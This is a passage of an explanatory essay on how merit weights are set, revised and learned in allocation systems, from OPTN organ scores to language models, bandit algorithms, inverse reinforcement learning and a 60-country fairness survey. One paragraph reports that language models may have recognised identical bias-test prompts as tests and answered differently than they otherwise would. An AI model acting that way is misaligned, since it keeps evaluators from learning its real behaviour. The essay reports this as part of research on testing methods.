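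The other main complaint is that fixed weights go out of date. The lung score still uses blood type compatibility estimates from 2019 donors. Freedman and colleagues collected their judgments in 2016 and 2017, so an exchange that adopted them today would be using a small group's views from about ten years ago. Opinions can change much faster than that, since some people answer differently when asked the same question again. A program with outdated weights keeps running normally, so people may not notice the problem.

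### Revising the weights on a schedule

Ageing is a reason to revisit the weights, but not necessarily to let the machine change them continuously. Designers can fix them for a set period and decide in advance when people will review them. Federal rules require OPTN to review its allocation policies periodically. For the latest change, OPTN plans monthly figures and a detailed report every three months, with results broken down by age, blood type, height, region and other features. The breakdown matters because the overall average can look good while one group does much worse, as happened to type O patients in 2023.

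How often designers should revise the weights depends on how quickly evidence accumulates. A federal representative told the lung committee that useful data would take about two months. A representative of the registry that had run the simulations replied that deaths on the waiting list are too rare for a short period to reveal much. If designers revise the weights more often than the evidence allows, they will mostly be reacting to random variation.

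Changing one thing at a time also makes it easier to tell what caused a result. In May 2026 OPTN changed both the weight on distance and the distance scale, after months of closer attention to out-of-sequence allocation. If out-of-sequence allocation declines further, it will be hard to say why. OPTN plans to analyse the months of closer attention separately, which should help a little.

An agreed schedule can also protect people from hurried changes. The board voted on the emergency measure first and invited public comment later. Sinha points out that OPTN then took almost six months to put it into effect, which makes the emergency look less urgent. Many of the comments were hostile, but not all. LifeLink of Florida, which recovers organs for transplant, commented on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* that out-of-sequence allocation deserves serious attention.

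The board did include one good safeguard. The change expires twelve months after taking effect unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it after public comment, so people who want to keep the new weights have to make a case for them.

If the weights have an expiry date, designers also have to decide what happens if nobody agrees on a replacement. Suppose Ana and Ben's weights counted only hours, and the surplus is split equally once they expire. Ben would then gain 1,500 euros by blocking every new proposal. If the old weights continued instead, Ana would have a reason to block changes. An outside mediator might work better than either default.

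The timing of a new weighting also matters. OPTN could rescore every lung patient on the same day because no patient had become ill to earn points. But Ana may have worked extra hours because she knew what they would pay. New weights for the cooperative should therefore apply only to future work, and the members should agree on them before the year begins, when nobody knows exactly how many hours each person will work.

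## The merit weights implicit in language models

Ana and Ben could ask a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to divide their 9,000 euros instead of using the formula. Its answer would imply some weighting of hours against money, but nobody chose that weighting. It comes from training on a huge amount of text and later training on which answers people preferred. The weighting is spread across billions of numbers in the model, and engineers can't identify a single number that sets the weight of hours.

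These merit weights are not predefined like those of the lung score, because nobody wrote them down before use. They are not learned during operation either, since an ordinary conversation changes only the prompt, the text that the model receives, and not the numbers inside the model. Mentioning that Ben looks after his father may shift the division, but only for that conversation. The merit weights can also change suddenly without anyone deciding that they should, because, as *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) points out, companies regularly update the models they offer under an unchanged name.

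### The ETHICS desert task

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset, an early attempt to test language models on questions of desert. In its desert task, a model classifies claims of the form "X deserves Y because of Z" as reasonable or unreasonable. Crowd workers wrote the claims in groups of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable, with only small differences in wording. A claim counted as reasonable if an impartial observer could see why an ordinary person would make it. The researchers discarded claims that the workers disagreed about.

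A model got credit only if it classified all the claims in a group correctly, so guessing would score about 6 percent. The published scores combine desert with a second task about treating similar cases alike. GPT-3 scored 15 percent when given a few examples, and the best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, scored 60 percent after training on the dataset.

Later scores are higher but hard to compare. *JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025) built a Japanese counterpart with the same strict scoring and reported desert separately. GPT-4o got 73 percent of the groups right. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 downloadable models and reported 0.77 out of 1 on the English justice tasks, but its measure gives credit for individual claims. A model that judged 77 percent of claims correctly, with errors scattered at random, would get all four claims in a group right only about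 35 percent of the time. Neither study covers the strongest commercial models of 2026.

Even a perfect score would reveal little about merit weights. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) reprints one group of claims about expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner. The expectation is reasonable because it is the speaker's birthday, but unreasonable because the speaker cheated on him. A birthday isn't a desert base, so these claims test the model on custom. Other claims are closer to merit, such as the example in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) of someone who claims to deserve a new car from their boss for cleaning the boss's house every day.

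In every case, though, the model only has to accept or reject the claim. It is reasonable to say that Ana deserves more because of her hours and that Ben deserves more because of his money. A model can accept both claims without showing how it would divide the surplus.

### Dividing goods among people with different tastes

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest division in ten problems from a 2007 questionnaire study. In each problem, a few people value three to six indivisible goods differently, and sometimes there is also money to share. The researchers put each problem to each model 100 times and compared the answers with those of the people in the original study.

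Hosseini and Khanna looked for three kinds of fairness. An equitable division minimizes the gap between the best-off and worst-off person, with each person valuing their own share. In an envy-free division, nobody prefers someone else's share to their own. A Rawlsian maximin division makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. They also checked for efficiency, for example whether the total value was as high as it could be.

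These can conflict. In one problem, three people value three goods as follows, and there are also five units of money to give out.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First person** | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| **Second person** | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| **Third person** | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose the first person gets good 1, the second gets good 2 and the third gets good 3. If the second person also gets the money, everyone has a value of 45, but the third person would rather have good 1. If the third person gets the money instead, nobody envies anybody, but the values are 45, 40 and 50. The equal division made up 55 percent of the human answers, and the envy-free one made up 13 percent. GPT-4o produced the equal division 8 times in 100, Gemini twice, and the other two models never.

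Across all ten problems, people proposed equitable divisions more often than the models did, while the models tended to propose envy-free or efficient ones. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah similarly found that several leading models put collective welfare ahead of equal benefits when told to be fair.

The results changed when Hosseini and Khanna let the models choose from a menu of four or five divisions, mostly the ones that people had proposed most often. In one problem, GPT-4o had produced the perfectly equal division once in 100 attempts and Claude never had, but both chose it from the menu more than 80 percent of the time. Gemini and Llama still hardly ever chose equal divisions.

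A possible reason, judging by the models' explanations, is that they often handed out the goods one at a time to whoever valued each one highly, which rarely ends in equality. A model can recognise an equal division on a list without the search needed to find one itself. The divisions a model produces therefore depend on its search skill as well as on any view of fairness it has. Newer models are much better at this sort of search, so the gap may have narrowed.

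Telling the models to care about equality did not help much. With that instruction, GPT-4o produced an equitable division about 17 percent of the time, and the other models almost never did. A designer who writes a principle into the prompt still has to check that the model follows it.

### Judging one's own share

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) made the model one of the recipients. Four pirates share ten items, and the model is told what each item is worth to its own pirate and which items that pirate gets. In one example, the pirate values the whole treasure at 236 dollars and its own share at 73, which is more than a quarter. Some questions ask whether the share is acceptable, and others ask whether the pirate would like to swap with someone else. In an earlier study, 150 people answered ten such questions each. Han and colleagues put the same 1,500 questions to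 every model, and their main table covers seven models, from the small Phi-4-14B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

The models gave the same answer as the corresponding person between 55 and 67 percent of the time. Phi-4 agreed most often, and GPT-5.6 Terra agreed 61 percent of the time, so more capable models were not more like people. Models and people ranked the kinds of division in the same order, but when everyone's share was visible, most models accepted envy-free divisions more often than people did and all other kinds less often. People accepted about half of the divisions that met only a weaker standard, such as that removing a single item would eliminate the envy, while the models with the most advanced reasoning accepted almost none.

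Indivisible goods often cannot be divided without envy, so a model that insists on envy-freeness when negotiating for Ben might turn down a deal he would have been happy with.

The models also acted more selfishly, though the evidence for this is mixed. When a swap would benefit both pirates, every model took it more than 80 percent of the time, while people took it less than half the time. That is hardly selfish, and some people may just have missed the opportunity. It is more telling that a substantial fraction of people made swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, which most models never did. Designers who want a machine to rate its own merit low, as Berberich and Diepold do, cannot assume that a language model starts out that way. (A model playing a pirate may of course behave differently from one dividing real goods.)

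The wording of the question greatly affected the answers. People judged 73 percent of shares fair when asked if the shares were acceptable, but only 31 percent when offered a swap. Phi-4's rate fell similarly, from 63 to 26 percent, but DeepSeek-R1's rose from 25 to 46 percent. The swap figures count refusing a swap as judging the share fair, which is debatable, since a person can think a share fair and still want a better one.

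Han and colleagues then tried fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Phi-4 improved on the questions about acceptability, but mainly by repeating the most common human answer. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40 percent. The researchers think current datasets are too small.

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, where they fine-tuned models on 3,960 human choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. The accuracy of one model, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58 to 77 percent. But a decision tree, a much simpler program, reached 78 percent after training on the same choices. If a few thousand choices are enough to learn people's weights, a designer may not need a language model to apply them.

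The experiments on goods and pirates measured fairness in general, not merit. Hosseini and Khanna's recipients differ only in their tastes, and no pirate has worked harder than the others. Han and colleagues say that the standards they tested leave out need and merit. A model could strongly favor envy-free divisions among equals and still give any weights to Ana's hours and Ben's money.

### Changing one feature at a time

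The most direct way to estimate a model's merit weights is to change one fact about a claimant and see how the division changes. Suppose a model gives Ana 5,400 of the 9,000 euros, a share of 0.6. She did two thirds of the hours and put in one third of the money. If the model follows the proportional rule and its two weights add up to 1, the weight w on hours must satisfy:

w × 2/3 + (1 − w) × 1/3 = 0.6

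This gives a weight of 0.8 on hours and 0.2 on money. To test the estimate, the tester can tell the model that Ana and Ben put in equal amounts of money, changing nothing else. Ana's share of the money put in rises from a third to a half, so she should gain 0.2 × 1/6 × 9,000 = 300 euros. If the model now gives her 5,700 euros, the weights fit so far. If it gives her 6,000, it may be ignoring money when the contributions are equal, and no fixed pair of weights will describe its behavior. The tester should also vary the names and the order of the people, since Hosseini and Khanna found that order affected the answers.

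Lukk ran a similar test of need, asking 14 models to divide 10,000 dollars among people who wanted help with rent, medical bills or education, and varying the cause of their hardship. On average, people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, got 469 dollars more than people who had caused it themselves, for example by quitting a job. Those who had caused it themselves got 691 dollars more than people with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. Among people with a stigmatised cause, those who had taken steps to recover got 795 dollars more than those who had not. These differences are large, given that an equal share among five people would be 2,000 dollars.

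The pattern matches survey findings about whom people consider deserving of welfare. But Lukk did not ask people to divide money among the same claimants, so the models may be harsher or more lenient than people. His figures mostly concern responsibility for need. The extra money for recovery comes closest to a reward for effort, but the appeals don't explicitly mention past contributions, so we can't tell from them how a model would weigh work like Ana's.

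He also found a problem with the method. When appeals differed only in a name that suggested the person's race, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the stories differed too, the average gap between White and other claimants rose from 36 to 121 dollars. The models may have recognised the first version as a test of bias, though equal shares are also the right answer to identical appeals. Changing one feature in otherwise identical records is the cleanest test of a merit weight, but it may be the easiest to recognise. Lukk's remedy is to vary the stories along with the feature, in a balanced pattern over many prompts, so that the effects of the stories cancel out.

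Some models may not have weights in the usual sense. Dickerson and colleagues gave models the eight patients from Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of the patients' drinking or health. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the patient who rarely drank. Unlike people, who made trade-offs, these models followed something like the strict priority rule.

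Asking models to choose between patients who differ in only one respect would not have revealed this. In a related experiment, most models agreed with the human majority when patients differed only in age or only in drinking. But when patients differed in both, many models gave priority to drinking, whereas people gave priority to age. Testers can learn which feature counts more only by making features conflict, because varying one feature shows only whether it counts for or against a patient. Even then, if a model always makes the same choice, testers can't tell how much more one feature counts, so to measure the size of a weight they should ask the model to divide a resource between patients.

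### Emotional wording

Any estimate of these weights holds only for prompts like the ones in the test. Saim and Jiang took 1,008 desert claims from ETHICS, added an emotion to each, such as "feeling pride", and had seven models rate how acceptable the claims were. With the smallest models, the emotion made the unreasonable claims score higher than the reasonable ones in up to 20 percent of groups of claims. With GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, this happened in 3 or 4 percent. Some of these changes may not be mistakes, since remorse, for example, can affect what a person deserves.

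Emotion can affect a model's recommendations even when it does not come from the claimant. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), inducing sadness unrelated to the case led many models to recommend more public assistance for people in financial trouble.

If Ana and Ben each wrote to the model to make their case, the better writer might get more money for the same work. The cooperative could avoid some of this by using the model only to read hours and money from the records, and using a formula to calculate each share. It would still have to check that the model doesn't count extra hours because of a moving letter.

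## Learning the weights from people during operation

Unlike a language model, whose implicit merit weights stay the same while people use it, a program that learns during operation keeps revising its estimates. It may be estimating how much merit each person has or what counts as merit. Suppose Ana and Ben's cooperative has agreed that merit means the quality of a member's work. The program still has to find out how good each member's work is, which it can do by watching. If the members have not agreed whether quality, hours or money should count, the program has to learn the definition of merit from how people judge divisions or make their own, because watching Ana work will not show which of these should count.

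### Learning who has more merit

Computer scientists often study learning under a fixed definition of merit as a bandit problem. A program repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it doesn't know, and it observes only the payoff of the option it chose. The cooperative's program might offer one member a well-paid order each week and record the customer's rating. An ordinary bandit program soon favours whoever has the best ratings so far, so a good worker who has one bad week may get few further orders with which to raise their rating.

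*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) proposed a condition, now often called meritocratic fairness, that rules this out. The program may give one person a better chance than another only if the first person's true average is higher. This must hold in every round, with high probability, even though the program never sees the true averages.

Their method gives each person a confidence interval, a range that very probably contains their true average. The range narrows as results come in, and halving its width takes about four times as many results. Suppose the ranges are 0.60 to 0.80 for Ana, 0.50 to 0.65 for Ben and 0.35 to 0.55 for Chloe. Ana is very probably better than Chloe, because their ranges don't overlap. But Ben might be as good as Ana, and Chloe might be as good as Ben, so Ben must have the same chance as Ana, and Chloe the same chance as Ben. All three therefore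 get a one-in-three chance until a gap opens that none of the ranges covers. The method then permanently excludes anyone below the gap.

This caution slows learning. With k people, an ordinary program starts to do clearly better than chance after a number of rounds proportional to k. Joseph and colleagues' program needs a number proportional to k³, so doubling the number of people multiplies the rounds needed by eight instead of two. They prove that no fair program can avoid this in the worst case, where people's averages, put in order, differ by small steps. The steps shrink as the number of people grows, and telling neighbours apart takes about k² results per person. Since everyone has an equal chance in the meantime, collecting that many results for all k people takes about k³ rounds.

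The cost also depends on how merit relates to the features on record. It stays manageable if merit is a weighted sum. If people qualify only by meeting every condition on an unknown list, the wait can grow exponentially with the number of features. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, found a milder cost for weighted sums in a setting where the candidates stay the same and the circumstances vary at random. Over T rounds, the total loss compared with always choosing the best candidate grows in proportion to (log T)² instead of log T. (They also show that a little tampering with the results can cause lasting unfairness without much affecting this total.)

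Programs of this kind can also learn weights, so they are easy to confuse with programs that learn what merit is. Joseph and colleagues mention that test scores may predict success at college less well among wealthy applicants who have tutors. A program could discover this and give the scores less weight for that group. But the weight would only reflect how well the scores predict success at college, which someone had already chosen as the definition of merit.

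Guaranteeing everyone a minimum share is another way to protect people while a program learns about them, besides treating them equally under uncertainty. Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*. Pairs of people played a shared game of Tetris, and a program decided who controlled the falling blocks on each turn. It learned who was scoring better and favoured that player, but gave each player at least 25, 33 or 50 percent of the turns. The weaker players trusted the program significantly more when the guarantee was 33 percent than when it was 25 percent. Teams did not score significantly worse when the turns were divided more equally.

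The weaker players also seemed to score less per turn when they had fewer turns, perhaps because they stopped trying. If so, the program partly created the difference in merit that it measured. Scores rose over time in two of the three versions, so a program that drops people permanently, as Joseph and colleagues' does, could drop someone who starts slowly but would later improve.

### A rule for updating the weights

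When the definition of merit is itself uncertain, the program needs a way to revise its weights. A simple rule is:

w_new = (1 − η)w_old + ηŵ

Here w_old is the current weighting, and ŵ is the weighting that best explains what people have recently said or done. The learning rate, η, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the program moves towards ŵ. If the weights in w_old and ŵ each add up to 1, so do the new weights. With a learning rate of 0, the weights stay at their predefined values. A rate of 1 replaces them with ŵ at each update, so they depend only on the latest evidence.

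Suppose the program starts by counting only hours, so it offers Ana 6,000 of the 9,000 euros. The members change this to 5,400, which implies a weight of 0.8 on hours and 0.2 on money. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on hours falls from 1 to 0.98. If the records are the same next time, the program will offer Ana 5,940 euros. After ten identical corrections, it will still offer her about 5,609 euros. Such slow learning may be fine for a program that divides food every day, but a cooperative that shares its surplus once a year would wait a decade for most of the change.

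A rate of 0.5 would bring the offer down to 5,700 euros after one correction and to almost exactly 5,400 after ten. It would also make the program overreact to unusual meetings. Suppose the weight on hours has settled at 0.8, and one year the members divide the surplus purely by money because Ben has just rescued the cooperative with a loan. The weight on hours then drops to 0.4, compared with 0.72 at the slower rate. The right rate depends on how often people's views change and how much their decisions vary for other reasons, so the designers have to estimate both.

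Setting an irrelevant feature's weight to zero at the start is not enough to exclude it. If family name starts at zero and its weight in ŵ becomes 0.05, the program will begin to reward it. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires every weight to lie strictly between 0 and 1, so nothing on the list can have a weight of exactly zero.

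### What people's reactions reveal

Finding ŵ is the hard part. A correction that includes figures is the most useful evidence, because it shows which division people wanted. However, one corrected division can determine only one unknown number. Ana and Ben's two weights add up to 1, so one correction is enough for them, but a program with five features would need several corrections involving different people.

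People often say only that a division was unfair. Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, imagined a regulator who recognises unfair treatment but cannot quantify the standard. The regulator points out violations without saying how serious they are. Their program still learns to avoid violations, the number of which grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Their proof assumes that the hidden standard has a particular mathematical form, but *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) later removed this assumption. These results are encouraging for programs that learn from complaints, but the regulator in both papers judges whether similar people received similar treatment. That would help if two members with the same record got different amounts, but it would not show how much more Ana should get than Ben.

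Praise and blame are even vaguer. In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) simulated agents that live on islands and can share food or rescue each other from drowning. Each agent has a level of courage, generosity and honesty. If an action brings the agent closer to its goal, the agent strengthens the virtue behind that action. Otherwise, it weakens that virtue. Stenseke suggests that the goal could be to receive more praise and less blame, provided the agent can tell the two apart.

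A program with merit weights would have more trouble using such a signal. If Ben complains about his share, the program can infer that he wanted more, but not whether it should raise the weight on money or lower the weight on standing. He may also be complaining only because he wants the money. The program learns more from people who had nothing to gain from the division, though they have less reason to comment on it.

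### Inverse reinforcement learning

Programs can also learn from how people share things among themselves, without asking anyone for an opinion. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A common version works as follows:

1. Record what people do, and describe each situation by a list of features.
2. Guess a reward function that gives every situation a value based on its features.
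3. Train an agent by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise this reward.
4. Compare how often the agent and the people end up in each situation.
5. Raise the value of situations that the people reach more often than the agent does, and lower the value of those they reach less often.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the agent behaves much like the people.

If the features describe who has worked how much and who receives what, the learned reward function contains an implicit merit weighting.

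Usually, though, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver choosing between two routes. The city route takes 1.8 units of time and 2.0 of fuel, and the motorway takes 2.1 of time and 1.2 of fuel. A driver who cares twice as much about time as about fuel chooses the motorway, even though it is slower, because its weighted total is 5.4 and the city's is 5.6. An observer who sees only this choice can infer that time has less than about 73 percent of the weight. That range includes the real driver's weights, but also those of a driver who does not care about time at all. Seeing the driver choose between other routes would narrow the range.

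Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a program that first learns from experts' comparisons how to measure each value, such as efficiency, and then infers each person's weights from their behaviour. They assume that everyone roughly agrees on the measures and that people choose in line with their values. Either assumption could fail in the cooperative. If Ana measures effort in hours and Ben measures it by how tired people are, the program will wrongly treat their disagreement about measurement as one about weights. And if Ben gives Ana a large share to avoid an argument, the program will count that share as what he thinks she deserves.

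### An experiment with onion soup

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the closest existing test of what Berberich and Diepold call learning "according to cultural preferences". They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each played a cooking game in which two chefs make onion soup in separate kitchens. One chef has to walk much further to fetch onions. The other can help by leaving onions on a counter between the kitchens, but this takes time away from making soup. In the first and third of three one-minute rounds, the participant had the kitchen with the shorter walk, and a computer-controlled chef in the other kitchen kept asking for help.

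In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to 2,958 recorded stretches of play from that round, each beginning when a participant picked up an onion and ending when they put it in their own pot or gave it away. The researchers trained one agent on each group's play and, for comparison, one on only the selfish stretches and one on only the generous ones.

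On a scale where having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the agent that learned from Latino participants valued the other chef having an onion at 0.27, and the agent that learned from White participants valued it at 0.08. The first value is more than three times the second, although Latino participants shared only about 1.7 times as many onions as White participants. The learned values rank the two groups in the correct order, but a designer should not treat them as measurements of each group's generosity, much less put them into the proportional rule.

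The researchers next tested whether the learned rewards would carry over to six new kitchens, which they made by moving the players, onions and counters. Helping was easier in some and harder in others. Without further training, the reward function learned from Latino participants favoured sharing more than the other function did in all six. This is evidence that the method learned more than a fixed route to the counter.

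In a more ambitious test, the agents received a regular income and could give money to a poorer agent. The agent trained on Latino participants donated more often. This result is less impressive because the researchers themselves had translated "other agent has onion" into "other agent has the resource" and carried over the values of 0.27 and 0.08. An agent that places more value on another agent having money will tend to give more. No people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the two groups would have behaved like their agents. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this and mention that Maasai men in East Africa play a standard trust game differently when it is presented as part of a local gift-giving tradition.

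The difference between the groups is also less certain than the agents' behavior suggests. It was statistically significant only in the first round. Participants who had received help in the second round shared significantly more in the third than they had at the start, so recent treatment, as well as background, affected sharing. Gender was also related to sharing, and women made up 78 percent of the White participants but only 52 percent of the Latino participants. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that gender, age, race and politics together explained only 8 percent of the variation in sharing, so a program could usually predict very little about a person's views from their background.

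A larger gap for merit weights is that the experiment measured altruism rather than merit. The chef in the worse kitchen had bad luck with the layout and had not earned anything, so sharing an onion looks more like a response to need or unfairness than a reward. To study merit, the researchers could vary how hard the other chef had worked and see whether participants shared more with hard workers.

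The agents also did not learn during operation. They learned from recordings of one round, and their reward functions then stayed fixed, so their weights count as predefined. Oliveira and colleagues hope that future agents will keep learning as a culture changes, but say it is still unclear how much data this would take.

### Averages and exemplars

Oliveira and colleagues' agents learned from everybody in a group. Berberich and Diepold would also use inverse reinforcement learning, but they would prefer a machine to learn from moral exemplars, people of outstanding character. They suggest that each "cultural zone" could choose its exemplars democratically. The two approaches might lead to very different merit weights, since a person whom everyone admires for fairness may divide things quite differently from most of her admirers.

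Learning from exemplars makes sense if most people fall short of their own standards. A program that copies average behaviour will also copy the average amount of favouritism. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, warn that agents that learn norms from existing behaviour may perpetuate unethical norms. An average also may not match anyone's view. If half the members would divide the surplus only by hours and half only by money, the average weighting gives Ana and Ben 4,500 euros each. That might be a good compromise, but none of the members proposed it.

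Stenseke points out that learning from exemplars requires somebody to decide who qualifies and why, and that people may disagree about who is virtuous. He proposes that an agent should learn from another if both have the same goal and the other has been more successful at reaching it. This can work between machines, but he concedes that human goals are hard to formalise. The test would also be circular for merit, because judging who divides goods most successfully requires a standard of good division. Choosing exemplars by vote avoids this circularity, but people might elect a nurse for her courage, and the agent would then also learn her views on how to divide bonuses.

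There is also very little data. Berberich and Diepold consider using accounts of historical exemplars, from Plutarch to religious texts, but conclude that there are probably too few and that the situations are too unlike modern ones. They propose collecting new examples from the public instead, though they admit these would be only as good as the people who supplied them. They hope people will behave better than usual because they know they are being recorded. That may be true, but in practice the system would still learn from something close to average behaviour, not from the best people. A more modest version might suit the cooperative. Its members could elect three people they trust to be fair, have them divide a few dozen invented surpluses, and fit the weights to their answers.

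### The case for learning and what it costs

The best reason to learn weights during use is that designers rarely know the people who will use their program. A software firm cannot tell whether a particular cooperative's members see it as a workplace or an investment, but their corrections will show it. The firm could also survey them, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that value surveys need a lot of human work, which limits their scale, and people's answers about imaginary cases may not match what they do with real money. Berberich and Diepold add that behaviour learned in one setting may not suit another, so a machine should ideally learn where people will use it.

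Learning can also help with cases that nobody foresaw. After Ben's night with the burst pipe, the members can reward him, and the program can learn from this if it has a record of what he did, such as a note in the shift log.

Moral views also change, and a program that keeps learning can adjust its weights to match without waiting for a committee to revise them. If members gradually come to value the training of newcomers, their corrections will raise the weight given to it. The program will also adjust its weights when members' views change for the worse.

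However, the program's early mistakes harm real people. In the example with a learning rate of 0.1, Ben loses 600 euros the first time if the members don't notice the error, and he would still be 540 euros short the second time. The cooperative could repay him later, but a scholarship fund can't easily give back a missed year at university. Joseph and colleagues' solution of giving people equal chances until the evidence is clear does not help here. It is a reasonable default if everyone agrees on what merit is, but if people disagree about the definition, equal shares already favour the side that wants them, as Aristotle's democrats did.

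Some learning programs also experiment on purpose. Berberich and Diepold warn that a machine that tries radically new actions could do serious harm, so they want limits on what it may try, and they think realistic simulations may be the best place to train it. A merit program has less need to experiment because it can learn from corrections to sensible proposals. But if the members who work most also put in the most money, ordinary divisions will reveal little about whether work or money counts for more. The program could ask the members about invented cases instead of giving someone an unusual share to see whether anyone objects.

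A learned weighting can be hard to justify. Berberich and Diepold consider this one of the most pressing problems for their virtuous machine, which would have to explain its actions by describing how its character formed. They add that if it learned through a neural network, people could hardly extract understandable reasons from it. Oliveira and colleagues are more optimistic, because their method attaches values to features that people can name, such as whether the other chef has an onion. A short list of merit weights is even easier to read. Ana can see that hours currently count for 0.87, but to find out why, she needs a record of every correction, who made it and how far it moved the weights. She may find that the figure comes from ten meetings, most of which she missed.

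## Whether a machine should follow a culture's view of merit

A program that learns merit weights from the people around it ends up with roughly their view of merit. Berberich and Diepold mention cultural preferences as something a machine might learn, but do not ask whether it should follow them. The question would hardly matter if every culture had the same view of merit, so it helps to know first how much these views differ.

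### An experiment in 60 countries

In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 65,000 people in 60 countries how to divide money between two workers. The polling company Gallup interviewed representative samples in 2018. Both workers had done the same job on an online marketplace, but one had earned a 6-dollar bonus and the other no bonus. Respondents could leave the bonus as it was, move 1.50 dollars to the other worker, or give each worker 3 dollars. They had no money at stake, and each choice applied to a real pair of workers. The final version of the paper appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026.

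Each respondent saw one of three versions, chosen at random. In the first, a lottery decided who got the bonus. In the second, the bonus went to the more productive worker. The third also used a lottery, but half of whatever the respondent took from the winner was lost, so an equal split left each worker with only 2 dollars.

The researchers measured inequality by dividing the gap between the two bonuses by their sum, which gives 1 if one worker keeps everything, 0.5 for the middle option and 0 for an equal split. *A global geography of justice*, in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, reports an average of 0.37 after a lottery, 0.42 when sharing the winnings was costly, and 0.68 when winnings depended on performance. Draft slides by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020), which have the same title as the paper, put the effect of performance at 0.26 instead of 0.31. With either figure, the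 cause of the inequality mattered at least five times as much as the cost of removing it.

Economists sort such choices into three fairness views. Egalitarians accept no inequality, whether it comes from performance or luck. Meritocrats accept inequality from performance but not from luck, and libertarians accept both. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that about 50 percent of people worldwide are meritocrats, 30 percent egalitarians and just under 20 percent libertarians.

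Each person saw only one version, so these shares are inferences about groups. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) explain the method in *Attitudes to inequality*. Egalitarians are the people who split equally even when performance decided, and libertarians are those who let the lottery winner keep more. The share of meritocrats is the share who accept inequality from performance minus the share who accept it from luck. If 70 percent of a country would reward the better worker and 20 percent would favour the lottery winner, the country has 30 percent egalitarians, 20 percent libertarians and 50 percent meritocrats. The subtraction works only if everyone who accepts inequality from luck would also accept it from performance.

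### Norway, China and the United States

After a lottery, Norwegians left the least inequality of any country in the study and Chinese respondents left the most. Norway's reputation for equality is still slightly misleading, because Norwegians were much less keen on equal shares when one worker had done better. "Norway isn't an egalitarian country, it's a meritocratic country," one of the researchers, Bertil Tungodden, comments in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*

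The 2020 slides also rank the countries. When performance decided the outcome, the United States and China were next to each other, both among the four countries that left the most inequality. After a lottery, the United States was near the middle and China was last. A program trained only on how people reward good work would treat Americans and Chinese as having much the same view of merit. It would also need data on how they respond to luck to detect the difference.

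The researchers' description of the merit view as mainly Western is roughly right. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, they found it mostly in democracies that are richer, more equal and more individualistic than other countries. But in the 2020 slides, Egypt, Jordan and Turkey were among the ten countries where performance made the most difference, so a designer who assumed that merit doesn't matter in Egypt would be wrong.

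The percentages for single countries are less reliable than the rankings. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that 35 to 40 percent of people in China and parts of East Asia accept inequality from luck, while AlphaGalileo reports that a majority in China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck. A different survey, covered by Science Norway, classified about 20 percent of Chinese respondents as libertarians, but it used the term for people who think the government should not redistribute income at all. A designer relying on these reports could put the share of Chinese people who accept inequality from luck anywhere from a fifth to more than half.

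Some of the choices are also hard to interpret. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024), in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?*, ask whether Chinese respondents reject merit or are just reluctant to choose. In the 60-country experiment, doing nothing left the winner with everything, so a respondent who thought it was not their place to interfere would look like a libertarian. Tungodden adds that cultures may understand luck differently, and that some do not recognise it at all because they see meaning in every event. The contrast with Norway does recur, though, in an experiment described by Urban (2025) in *Fair or Unfair?*. Over 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided whether to even out rewards between two children, and the Norwegians did so far more often.

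### Differences within a country

In an earlier study, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that Americans accept significantly more inequality than Norwegians in identical situations. The two countries have similar shares of meritocrats, and the gap arises mainly because the United States has more libertarians and Norway more egalitarians. A program that learned one weighting for each country would not capture that many Americans and Norwegians agree with each other and disagree with their neighbours.

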